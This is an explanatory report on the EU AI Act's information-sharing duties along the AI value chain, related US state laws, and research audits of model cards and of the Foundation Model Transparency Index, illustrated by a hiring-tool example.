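Article 25(2) covers a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose an employer buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank applicants. The employer then becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves, and the assistant's original supplier has to cooperate. The earlier text required "necessary information" and reasonable technical access. The new one adds that, where relevant, the supplier must:

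- provide enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing

This is much closer than Annex XII to what a company needs to know before relying on a system. But the supplier doesn't have to provide any of it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious suppliers can say so in their terms of service, and many probably will.

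Article 25(4) applies to a company that sets out to build a high-risk system, like the integrator in the example. The integrator and each third party that supplies a component must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply fully with the Act, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". The amendment adds AI models to the list of components by name, which confirms that a model's developer can be such a third party.

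Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't have to make these agreements, but the exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model may not have to give integrators the Annex XII documentation, but on the wording of Article 25(4) it still needs a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on the model. The article doesn't specify how a developer would reach an agreement with someone who downloaded the model anonymously.

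The amendment also added breaches of both paragraphs to the Act's list of offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

These changes have no practical effect on the hiring tool yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The EU's legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

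If the integrator lawfully sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't directly address whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change, which matters because integrators have to move to new models when developers retire old ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

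### From the integrator to the employer and the applicant

Once the rules apply, the integrator must give the employer instructions for use under Article 13. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose and accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups of people it will assess. They must also help the employer interpret the scores, and describe the human oversight measures and any changes the integrator planned in advance. The notice about Polish applications would fit well in these instructions.

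Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions and to have competent people oversee the tool. The employer must tell its workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants if it uses one to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a rejected applicant ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

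The amendment did not change the start date of Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally existed since 2 August 2026. But the article refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. An applicant who demanded an explanation before then would probably face an argument about whether the tool legally counts as high-risk yet.

Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the tool and to inform the integrator and the authorities if it finds that normal use may put people at risk. It must report serious incidents immediately. The integrator must collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use, but the Act does not oblige it to tell the model's developer what it finds. If twenty employers report the same fault and the model is the cause, the developer may hear of it only if the integrator chooses to report it or has agreed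 to in a contract.

### Who has to make agreements with whom

Article 25(4) is written as if a high-risk product had one maker and a few suppliers that the maker knew well. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what happens when those suppliers have suppliers of their own. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published the paper in June 2026, shortly before the EU adopted the amendment.

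Schnurr distinguishes bilateral from sequential arrangements. In a bilateral one, every supplier, however far upstream, gives its information directly to the provider of the high-risk system. In a sequential one, each company collects information from its own suppliers and passes on what the next company needs.

Suppose the maker of the hiring tool has three direct suppliers: a company that sells an assistant built on someone else's model, a document-reading service and a data company. Each of these has four suppliers of its own, and none of those suppliers are shared.

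| Information agreements | Bilateral | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by the maker of the hiring tool | 15 | 3 |
| Signed by each direct supplier | 1 | 5 |
| Signed by each supplier further upstream | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |
| Between companies that don't otherwise deal with each other | 12 | 0 |

Both arrangements take the same number of agreements for a single product, but the sequential one spares the maker of the hiring tool from finding and negotiating with twelve companies it has never dealt with. It also takes fewer agreements when several products share suppliers. If ten hiring tools all used these same companies, the bilateral arrangement would take 150 agreements and the sequential one 42, because the twelve upstream agreements would serve all ten products.

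The wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement, since it mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and third parties. Schnurr nevertheless recommends the sequential one, because a provider can't make an agreement with a company it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know its component is being used. Schnurr finds some legal support in a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system" and so could limit the duty to components the provider has chosen itself.

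AI agents make the problem harder. A hiring agent might use a web search service to look up an applicant's former employer, so the company behind the agent and the search company are connected only while the software is running. The search company does not know that it has become part of a recruitment system. Its service may be free, but it is seldom offered under an open-source licence, so the exception in Article 25(4) would usually not cover it.

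Schnurr would therefore apply the duty only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. In the example, Article 25(4) would then govern three of the fifteen agreements. The other twelve would depend on what each direct supplier negotiated with its own suppliers. Schnurr acknowledges that the article barely addresses these twelve, and calls for official guidance. This gap seems to me the weakest part of an otherwise practical proposal.

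 The assistant's maker might owe the integrator facts about a model that it had never secured the right to obtain.

Under Schnurr's reading, suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed the component for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Members of the think tank, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input, but Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. Microsoft sells components that other companies build into their products, so it would benefit from a narrow reading of the duty, but the practical objection to the bilateral arrangement holds regardless of who benefits. The European Commission plans to issue guidelines on value-chain responsibilities, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

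### Whether the integrator gets enough to prove conformity

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, argue that a company using another developer's model may be unable to collect the evidence it needs. With developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned the legal requirements into a checklist of questions for a recruitment system. The system uses a third-party model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

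The integrator is legally responsible for such a system, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence. Punzi and colleagues expect this gap to affect employers and job applicants too, because an employer can't oversee a tool properly if the integrator lacks information about it, and the applicant bears the consequences. Comparing some of the requirements with Annex XII shows where the gap is widest.

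| The integrator has to deal with | Annex XII provides | The integrator can find out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risks (Article 9) | Intended tasks and the acceptable use policy | Risks in its own product, but not those the developer has already found |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | Types, origins and curation methods | Very little about the model's training data |
| Logs (Article 12) | Nothing specific | What it sent to the model and what came back |
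| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | No test results | A great deal, by testing the finished tool |

The criticism is therefore strongest for data and known risks. An integrator can measure how often its tool puts qualified Polish applicants below the interview line, but it can't examine the training data to find out why. The developer may have investigated that question and recorded its checks for bias in the file for the authorities. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* similarly complained that, under the third draft of the Code, developers would send their risk-management documents only to the AI Office, so integrators couldn't see how developers had reached their decisions.

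Punzi and colleagues base their argument on the law and one abstract system. Their argument shows that the Act doesn't guarantee the integrator the evidence it needs, but not how often developers refuse to supply it. A large integrator may get far more than the legal minimum through its contract. The argument concerns the documentation duties in force today. The written agreements under Article 25(4) could fill much of the gap from December 2027.

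The arguments for giving integrators less information concern trade secrets and proportionality. The Act protects confidential business information even where it requires disclosure. Schnurr adds that answering requests costs money, especially for a supplier with thousands of customers, and that large numbers of speculative questions would delay answers to legitimate ones. If the duties were too heavy or too vague, suppliers might refuse to sell for high-risk uses, including medical ones where AI could do a lot of good.

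Schnurr proposes tying each request to a specific legal duty and allowing broader requests about components that have more influence on the system's risks. At a minimum, the supplier would have to provide whatever the integrator needs to comply and can't reasonably find out itself. By that standard, a hiring company would have a strong claim to the developer's findings on bias and a weaker one to accuracy figures it could measure on its own.

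Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a poor one to withhold the error rate on Polish CVs, which any rival with API access could estimate. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing sensitive performance data under confidentiality agreements, and showing the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for that last option. Confidentiality agreements would also need an exception for anything the integrator must include in its instructions for use. Otherwise, an integrator that complied with Article 25 could be unable to comply with Article 13.

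### California and Colorado

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. When these developers release a new model, they have to publish a report giving the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

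SB 53 gives integrators no special right to information, but anyone can read the report it requires, including the employer and the applicant. They could learn from it whether the model supports Polish, but not how well. The report's risk assessments cover events such as mass deaths, not unfair hiring.

Apart from federal rules for health software, Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, is a closer US counterpart to the EU's duties. It covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including hiring. It defines a "developer" as anyone who develops or substantially modifies such a system, so the integrator in the example would count as one.

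As passed, the law required the developer to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations and risks of discrimination, and a description of how the developer had tested it for performance and discrimination. A developer that discovered its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, would have 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and all known deployers. Annex XII does not require developers to describe such tests or send such warnings.

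In 2025 Colorado's legislature delayed the start of these duties from February to 30 June 2026, which gave it another session to rewrite the law. The 2024 text still shows how a state might design such duties, but it isn't a reliable guide to what Colorado requires now.

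## Audits of the documents published with open-weight models

A developer that releases an open-weight model under a free licence usually has no duty under the EU's AI Act to give integrators documentation. If the maker of the hiring tool builds on such a model, the public model card may be all the information it gets. Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, is the main place to find these cards. Researchers can download them without permission, which makes them much easier to audit than documents that companies exchange in private.

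*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted about 3.03 million models on Hugging Face in September 2026. Two-thirds had a card, which is a text file called README, often with a block of machine-readable details at the top. That share is a poor measure of the cards' quality, because even a one-line file counts as a card.

Researchers audit the cards by picking a sample, such as the most downloaded models, and recording what kinds of information each card contains. Some read the cards and fill in a checklist, while others search the text for keywords or run software that sorts it into fields. Because of these choices, two audits of 500 cards each, published about a year apart, produced very different results.

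### The 500 most downloaded models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026 for four things.

| | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-related content | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
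| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety-related content is a high estimate. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords under twelve headings taken from a US government guide to the risks of generative AI. The heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the one for information security includes "capabilities". A card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" therefore counts under both. These were the two most common headings, with 256 and 288 models respectively. Bias came third with 183 models, or 37%, but "bias" is also a technical term for a number inside a neural network. The search could also miss useful cards, because "limitation" and "intended use" were not on the keyword list.

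The licence figure also needs a caveat, because developers can state a licence just by filling in a label. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats a permissive label as credible only if the licence text and a copyright notice accompany it.

How much a card contained depended mainly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google had many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation (R² below 0.01).

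### Vague warnings and undisclosed lineage

Chae and colleagues make two main complaints about what the cards contain. The first is that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content". These are of little use to an integrator. To repeat the developer's test on its own product, it would need to know what was tested, how often the model failed, and what got past the safeguards, such as role-play or a request that escalates over several turns.

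They also complain about how cards treat model lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a developer made a model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A developer may also have used a different model to write training examples or grade answers. Cards seldom disclose this in any standard way, so an integrator can't tell whether a model's refusals or weaknesses came from another model. The bird-classifier experiment described earlier suggests that a choice made early in the chain could still affect a model after someone else had fine-tuned it. If the hiring tool's model had learned from another model with a known bias against career gaps, the integrator wouldn't know to look up reports about that model. Companies sometimes don't name the base model used in a finished product either.

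Chae and colleagues did not quantify either complaint. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), a much smaller study, gives some support to the first. It compared ten cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Earlier researchers had singled out five of the cards for praise, and the other five belonged to models then trending on the site. All ten explained the quality of the training or evaluation. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and none described how the developer protected the privacy of people in the data. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, but they show that a card can be good by the site's standards and still leave out most of what ethics guidelines call for.

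### Licences that allow what the use policy forbids

Of the 500 models, 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, most often Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63). These licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, provided they keep certain notices. An acceptable use policy forbids some purposes, so a developer that issues one alongside a permissive licence contradicts itself.

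Chae and colleagues argue that in such a conflict the licence often takes precedence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring users to accept anything, and it already lists all the conditions for redistribution, which leaves no obvious place for a ban on particular uses. A developer could still claim that its policy is a separate contract, but US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce linked terms when the user had no clear notice of them.

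Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and nearly all of them have the Apache licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them that covers high-risk uses, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Including it would raise the share of models with a use policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. An integrator building a hiring tool on a Qwen model could read everything in the download and conclude that it was free to go ahead, without learning that the developer had published restrictions elsewhere. The policy may be weak as a contract, but integrators can still learn from it which uses the developer worries about.

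Meta makes its use policy part of the licence for its Llama models. The Chinese company DeepSeek does something similar for its main models, but its distilled models come with the MIT licence plus the terms of whichever models they were built on. Integrators therefore need to know which models a distilled model was built on to work out what they may do with it.

Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models, with a use policy attached. This would remove the contradiction, but developers could lose their exemption under the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that the exemption covers only models that people may use without restrictions. A developer that adopted the new licence would probably have to give integrators the documentation described in Annex XII. Integrators would benefit, but the requirement would give developers a reason to keep the permissive licence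 and put their restrictions on a separate web page.

### Why another audit of 500 cards looks so much worse

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the model cards of 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked each card for 39 items from Hugging Face's template and rated the information on each item as full, partial or absent. The study used the majority rating for each item.

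Of the model cards audited, 99% had no information on out-of-scope uses, and 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations. About 85% did not describe the model's direct use, and 68% did not identify the training data. For 23% of the models, it was unclear what the output meant. For example, a model might answer "Label0" or "Label1", and the user would have to guess which one meant positive.

| | Kadasi and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
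|---|---|---|
| Sample | 500 most downloaded sentiment classifiers, August 2024 | 500 most downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 |
| Method | Four people read each card | Keyword search |
| What counted | Information that the template asks for | A matching word anywhere in the card |
| Main result | About 4% cover bias, risks and limitations | 75.2% contain safety-related content |

Part of the difference comes from the samples. Chae and colleagues chose from the whole site, so many of their models come from large companies with staff to write documentation. Kadasi and colleagues chose from 1,207 sentiment classifiers, of which the first 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads. The other 400 models in their sample had hardly any users, and their makers had little reason to write much.

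The methods also measure different things. The keyword search would count a hypothetical card containing only the sentence "This model shows strong capabilities in multilingual environments" under weapons, information security and environmental impact, although a person using the template would find nothing about risk in it. Chae and colleagues' figure for bias, 37%, is a closer match for what Kadasi and colleagues were looking for, but it is still about nine times as high as theirs. Reading the 2026 cards against the same template would show how much of that gap comes from the sample and how much from the method.

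Broader samples give results much closer to those of the hand inspection. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, analysed 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the risk text was copied word for word from an original set of 2,672 cards. Copying can be reasonable, since a fine-tuned model may share its parent's weaknesses. But fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, and a copied section wouldn't show whether it has.

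A third method produced similar results. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to turn the documentation of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into AI bills of materials. All of these lists had the basic fields that the format requires, but entries on limitations and responsible use were sparse or missing. The software may overlook facts written in ordinary prose, so the model cards could be somewhat more complete than these results suggest.

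An integrator that picks an obscure model will therefore probably find nothing about its limits in its documentation. The chance of finding something is much higher for the most downloaded models, perhaps one in three or more.

### Popularity and the length of cards

The finding that downloads don't predict documentation seems to conflict with other research. Kadasi and colleagues found a fairly strong rank correlation, about 0.62, between a model's downloads and the completeness of its card. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models, using data they collected in February 2026. The top 10% by downloads had cards with a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%.

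The most likely explanation is that Chae and colleagues sampled only very popular models. Differences in popularity among such models may have little effect on how much their developers write, even if popularity matters across a wider range. The other two samples range from widely used models to ones with few users.

The effect in Wu and colleagues' study is small. A randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time. Length is also a poor measure of candour, since code examples and links to papers make a card longer too. Wu and colleagues looked more closely at 18 popular cards and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them.

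None of these studies shows that a good card attracts users. Popular models may have fuller cards because their developers have more time or because users keep asking questions.

### From 2024 to the AI Act

Audits are usually compared with one that Liang and colleagues published in 2024, which covered 32,111 cards. According to Rao and colleagues, it found sections on risks and limitations in 17% of all the cards and in 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that fewer than half of the models on the site had a card at that time; two-thirds now do. The share of cards that discuss risks does not appear to have risen similarly, although the audits' methods differ too much to establish a trend.

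About a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards for mentions of the Act. Only 1,394 cards mentioned it, about one in 3,000. Two people classified every mention by hand.

Among the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 94% made a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some authors declared that their model complied, while others said that users were responsible for complying. Few explained how anyone had achieved compliance. Nine of the 1,394 cards claimed that the Act didn't apply, one of them on the basis of a computing power threshold that appears only in non-binding guidance.

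The low number is weak evidence of lawbreaking. A card can meet the Act's requirements without naming the Act, and most models on Hugging Face are probably too specialised or too small for the rules on general-purpose models, or are exempt. But the number does show that an integrator with a legal question will rarely find the answer on a card.

Users can raise such questions in public discussions attached to each model, which could carry information back to developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions in which users alleged a breach of the Act. One user started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of those.

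### A standard form for safety information

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to go with the model card. It asks developers to:

- name the base model and any other models that supplied training data or feedback
- describe how they trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and whether people or another model judged the results
- report how the model responded to direct requests, role-play, escalating conversations and attempts to bypass its safeguards
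- list known failures, and whatever they did not test

The form makes benchmark scores optional but strongly recommends disclosing lineage. It also tells anyone who modifies the model to retest it and not to copy the old card word for word.

The last item on the list is perhaps the most useful for integrators. The form has a box to tick if the developer has not systematically tested safety across languages, so a developer that never tried Polish would have to tick it or dishonestly leave it blank. But the form covers safety fairly narrowly. It includes a general question about demographic bias, and a developer could complete every part without giving an error rate for ranking CVs.

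Chae and colleagues take seriously the objection that compulsory disclosure often fails. Consumers ignore privacy notices, and long forms can obscure the facts that matter. They reply that integrators are more expert than consumers. That is a fair answer about readers, but it doesn't address whether publishers will fill in the cards. Many model publishers already leave most of a shorter template empty, and a form several pages long may produce more blanks.

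### Cards written by language models

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested whether a language model could write model cards. They took 48 popular models with long, detailed cards, removed the cards, and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any research papers. They then asked it to write new cards with a source for every statement.

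A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards (54%) to be entirely correct. The other 22 each had errors in one to three sections, with a median of one. Each card has roughly 34 sections, so about 2% of all sections contained an error. In most of the errors, the card didn't match the source it cited, for instance on the size of a dataset. About 23% of the errors were guesses, such as inferring a model's language from its name.

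These figures are less certain than they look because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the cards, was also one of the two main jurors, and the researchers did not check the alleged errors by hand. The researchers had also chosen well-documented models, and the most valuable input was the research papers, which many models on Hugging Face don't have.

The drafts were weakest on the subjects that the original cards already neglect. Three of the human-written cards had nothing under caveats, compared with 12 of the generated ones. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a test with 2,541 models and datasets. The best language model they tried left out 21% of the fields that a complete model card should contain, and the section on ethical considerations was among the hardest to fill. They recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

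Toma and colleagues also asked a language model to rearrange existing cards under standard headings without adding anything. It kept most of the content, but it made something up or misread the original in about 10% of the sections. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations had the most problems, each in 15 of the 48 cards. The language model would list "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" as intended users when the original named few or none of these groups. It also added broad claims about safety practices to the card for one DeepSeek model.

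Invented statements like these would raise a card's score in a keyword audit while making the card less reliable. If automatic drafting becomes common, researchers will need to check the evidence behind the statements as well as count them.

Both studies used language models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes in copying and citing. Automatic drafting is most useful for facts already in the developer's files, such as the licence, the architecture and the training data. Even a newer language model can't supply the results of tests that nobody ran, so the developer has to test for risks before using one to draft that section.

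### Whether the statements are true and anyone reads them

An audit can confirm that a model card reports a test score without showing that the score is right. Kadasi and colleagues tried to check the scores by testing the sentiment classifiers themselves. About 88% of the models with a comparable score did worse than their cards had reported, and the researchers conclude that the cards overstated performance. But hardly any of the cards named the data behind the score, so the researchers had to use other datasets from similar fields. A classifier may do well on film reviews and badly on tweets, so a lower score on different data doesn't necessarily mean that the card exaggerated.

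The classifiers' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.74 on the cards to 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics. This is good evidence that integrators shouldn't expect a published score to hold for their own data, even if it was reported honestly.

Even simple facts can be hard to verify. Toma and colleagues found that the research paper for the language model BLOOM gives its vocabulary as 250,680 items, while the model's configuration file gives 250,880. An auditor who checked a model card against the paper could mark the correct number as wrong.

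Audits reveal even less about readers. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced 6,999 models to 136,375 entries for software projects that use them, or about 19 per model, so an omission from one card can affect many products. But a programmer can add a model to a product with a line of code without opening its card, and automated programs account for some of the downloads, as Wu and colleagues point out. To learn whether anyone read a card before choosing a model, or changed a product because of it, researchers have had to ask the people who publish and reuse the models.

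## Audits of what the large AI companies disclose

An integrator that buys access to a large company's model usually gets far more documentation than one that downloads an obscure model from Hugging Face. The main audit of what these companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities has issued three times since October 2023. A "foundation model" is roughly the same thing as a general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team scored 13 companies for the latest edition, which came out in December 2025.

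### How a company earns a point

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and each "yes" earns one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its test results, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, from usage policies to incident reports.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to answer the questions for their flagship model, and seven did. For six others, the team gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

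Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, shows how strict the standard for a point is. OpenAI earned the point for capability tests because it published precise results in its system card on launch day. It missed the point for letting outsiders repeat those tests because the testing software and prompts it had published didn't cover every test. It also missed the point for describing how researchers can get free access because it hadn't published its selection criteria.

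A company can therefore score zero on an indicator despite giving a partial answer. It can also earn a point without disclosing the fact in question, by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it. All the indicators count equally, so a company gains as much by publishing its organisation chart as by publishing the results of its risk tests, although only the test results would help the maker of a hiring tool.

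### Who scores well

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2025 scores ranged from 14 to 95.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Who wrote the report | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | Company | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | Both |
| Google | 41 | Company | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | Businesses |
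| OpenAI | 35 | Company | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | Both |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | Index team | Both |

(One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses score 68 on average, compared with 30 for those that serve both markets and 22.5 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. The four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. But they still lead the other companies that wrote their own reports, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which average 36.

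Customer demand may not be the whole explanation, since Amazon scores below the overall average. The top-scoring companies may also have less to protect. Only IBM and Writer gave a cost for their models, $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power. They attribute most of the variation to companies' own choices, but openness is an easier choice for a cheap model than for one that rivals would pay a great deal to copy.

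IBM's answers also closely follow the format of the examples that the index team sent out. This makes them easy to compare, but IBM's score of 95 therefore partly measures how well it filled in the form. The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the results.

The five companies with open-weight flagships average 50 and the others 35, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, are in the bottom half. Alibaba's low score is consistent with the audit of its Qwen model cards on Hugging Face.

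Companies also gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's entry lists the information for 27 indicators as proprietary, and Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals or attackers work out how it builds models, and that describing training data could help someone poison it. Google's reasons, like trade secrecy in general, justify withholding training methods better than they justify withholding test results.

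### Did companies really become less open?

The fall from 58 to 41 in one year may partly reflect changes to the index itself. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues adapted 36 from the old list, wrote 55 new ones, and deliberately made several harder to satisfy. For example, to earn a point for describing a model's capabilities, a company now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for, whereas a vague description had previously been enough.

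The set of companies scored also changed. Five that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and the four that joined averaged 21.5. The decline was much smaller among the companies scored in both years.

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

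In the last row, five of the seven companies scored lower than before, though IBM's gain of 31 points hides some of the losses. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI lost 14, and Mistral, whose report the index team wrote in 2025, lost 37.

Who writes the report matters because a company can use it to publish facts that were not public before. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 had an average total score of 54, and the others averaged 25. To check whether the companies that took part were simply more open, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. The companies that wrote reports still scored higher on these, averaging 4.6 points to the others' 3.5, but the gap was much smaller than in the total scores.

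The same effect helps explain the earlier rise. In 2024, companies wrote their own reports for the first time, and each published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But much of the improvement depended on companies agreeing to fill in a questionnaire, and the share of contacted companies that submitted reports has since fallen from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

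Specific answers are better evidence of decline than the averages. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its cloud provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. In 2024, Amazon promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move, a promise that matters far more to an integrator than the name of a cloud provider. For its newer Nova models, Amazon said that it does not publish its procedure for new versions, though its cloud platform labels each model's life-cycle stage.

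Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, avoided the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators to 41 open model releases. The indicators all concern how developers first train a model on large amounts of data. Where a family had several releases, they compared each with the one before. The later release scored lower in 11 of the 24 comparisons, higher in six and the same in seven. In total, the later releases lost 38 points and gained 28, a net loss of less than half a point per comparison.

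Their results confirm the direction of the change but suggest that it is gradual, at least for open models and this part of their development. A language model did the first round of scoring, and both researchers then checked every entry. They gave a new release no credit for facts in an older document unless the developer stated that those facts still applied, so some of the losses may mean only that a developer didn't repeat itself. But this is still a problem for an integrator that changes models, because it can't safely assume that the old description is still true.

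A model's total score can also rise while its developer discloses less of what a particular reader needs. Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2 but lost the point for disclosing the mix of languages in its training data. A company that wanted to screen applications in Polish therefore had better information about the older model's training languages.

A later audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades companies on their safety practices, including transparency. Anthropic came first, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Mistral came last. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's record can evidently change within months, so the 2025 transparency scores, which cover models such as o3 and Claude 4, may not hold for the same companies' current models.

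### What an integrator can find out

A few indicators that affect the hiring tool maker's own decisions matter more to it than the total score. Wan and colleagues report these results for some of them.

| What the developer discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A change log | 13 |
| Which uses it permits and prohibits | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Which other models it made this one from | 7 |
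| How it numbers and retires versions | 7 at most |
| Which outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| The mix of languages in the training data | 1 or 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

Companies nearly always publish their terms of use, lists of banned uses and good test results. The terms and lists help a developer defend itself in court, and the good results help it sell the model. Results about risk do neither, and may help someone suing the developer. Nine companies list the risks they considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published test results for those risks at release.

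The last row affects how much anyone can conclude from the capability results, because a high score may reflect memory more than ability if the model saw the test questions during training. No company reports the overlap between training data and test questions for all its tests, so an integrator has good reason to run its own test on applications that the developer can't have collected.

A disclosure that earns a point may still not give the integrator the information it needs. OpenAI's entry on capability tests cites an average accuracy of 0.888 across 13 languages. That average can be high even if the model does badly in one of the languages, and the test used exam-style questions rather than CVs.

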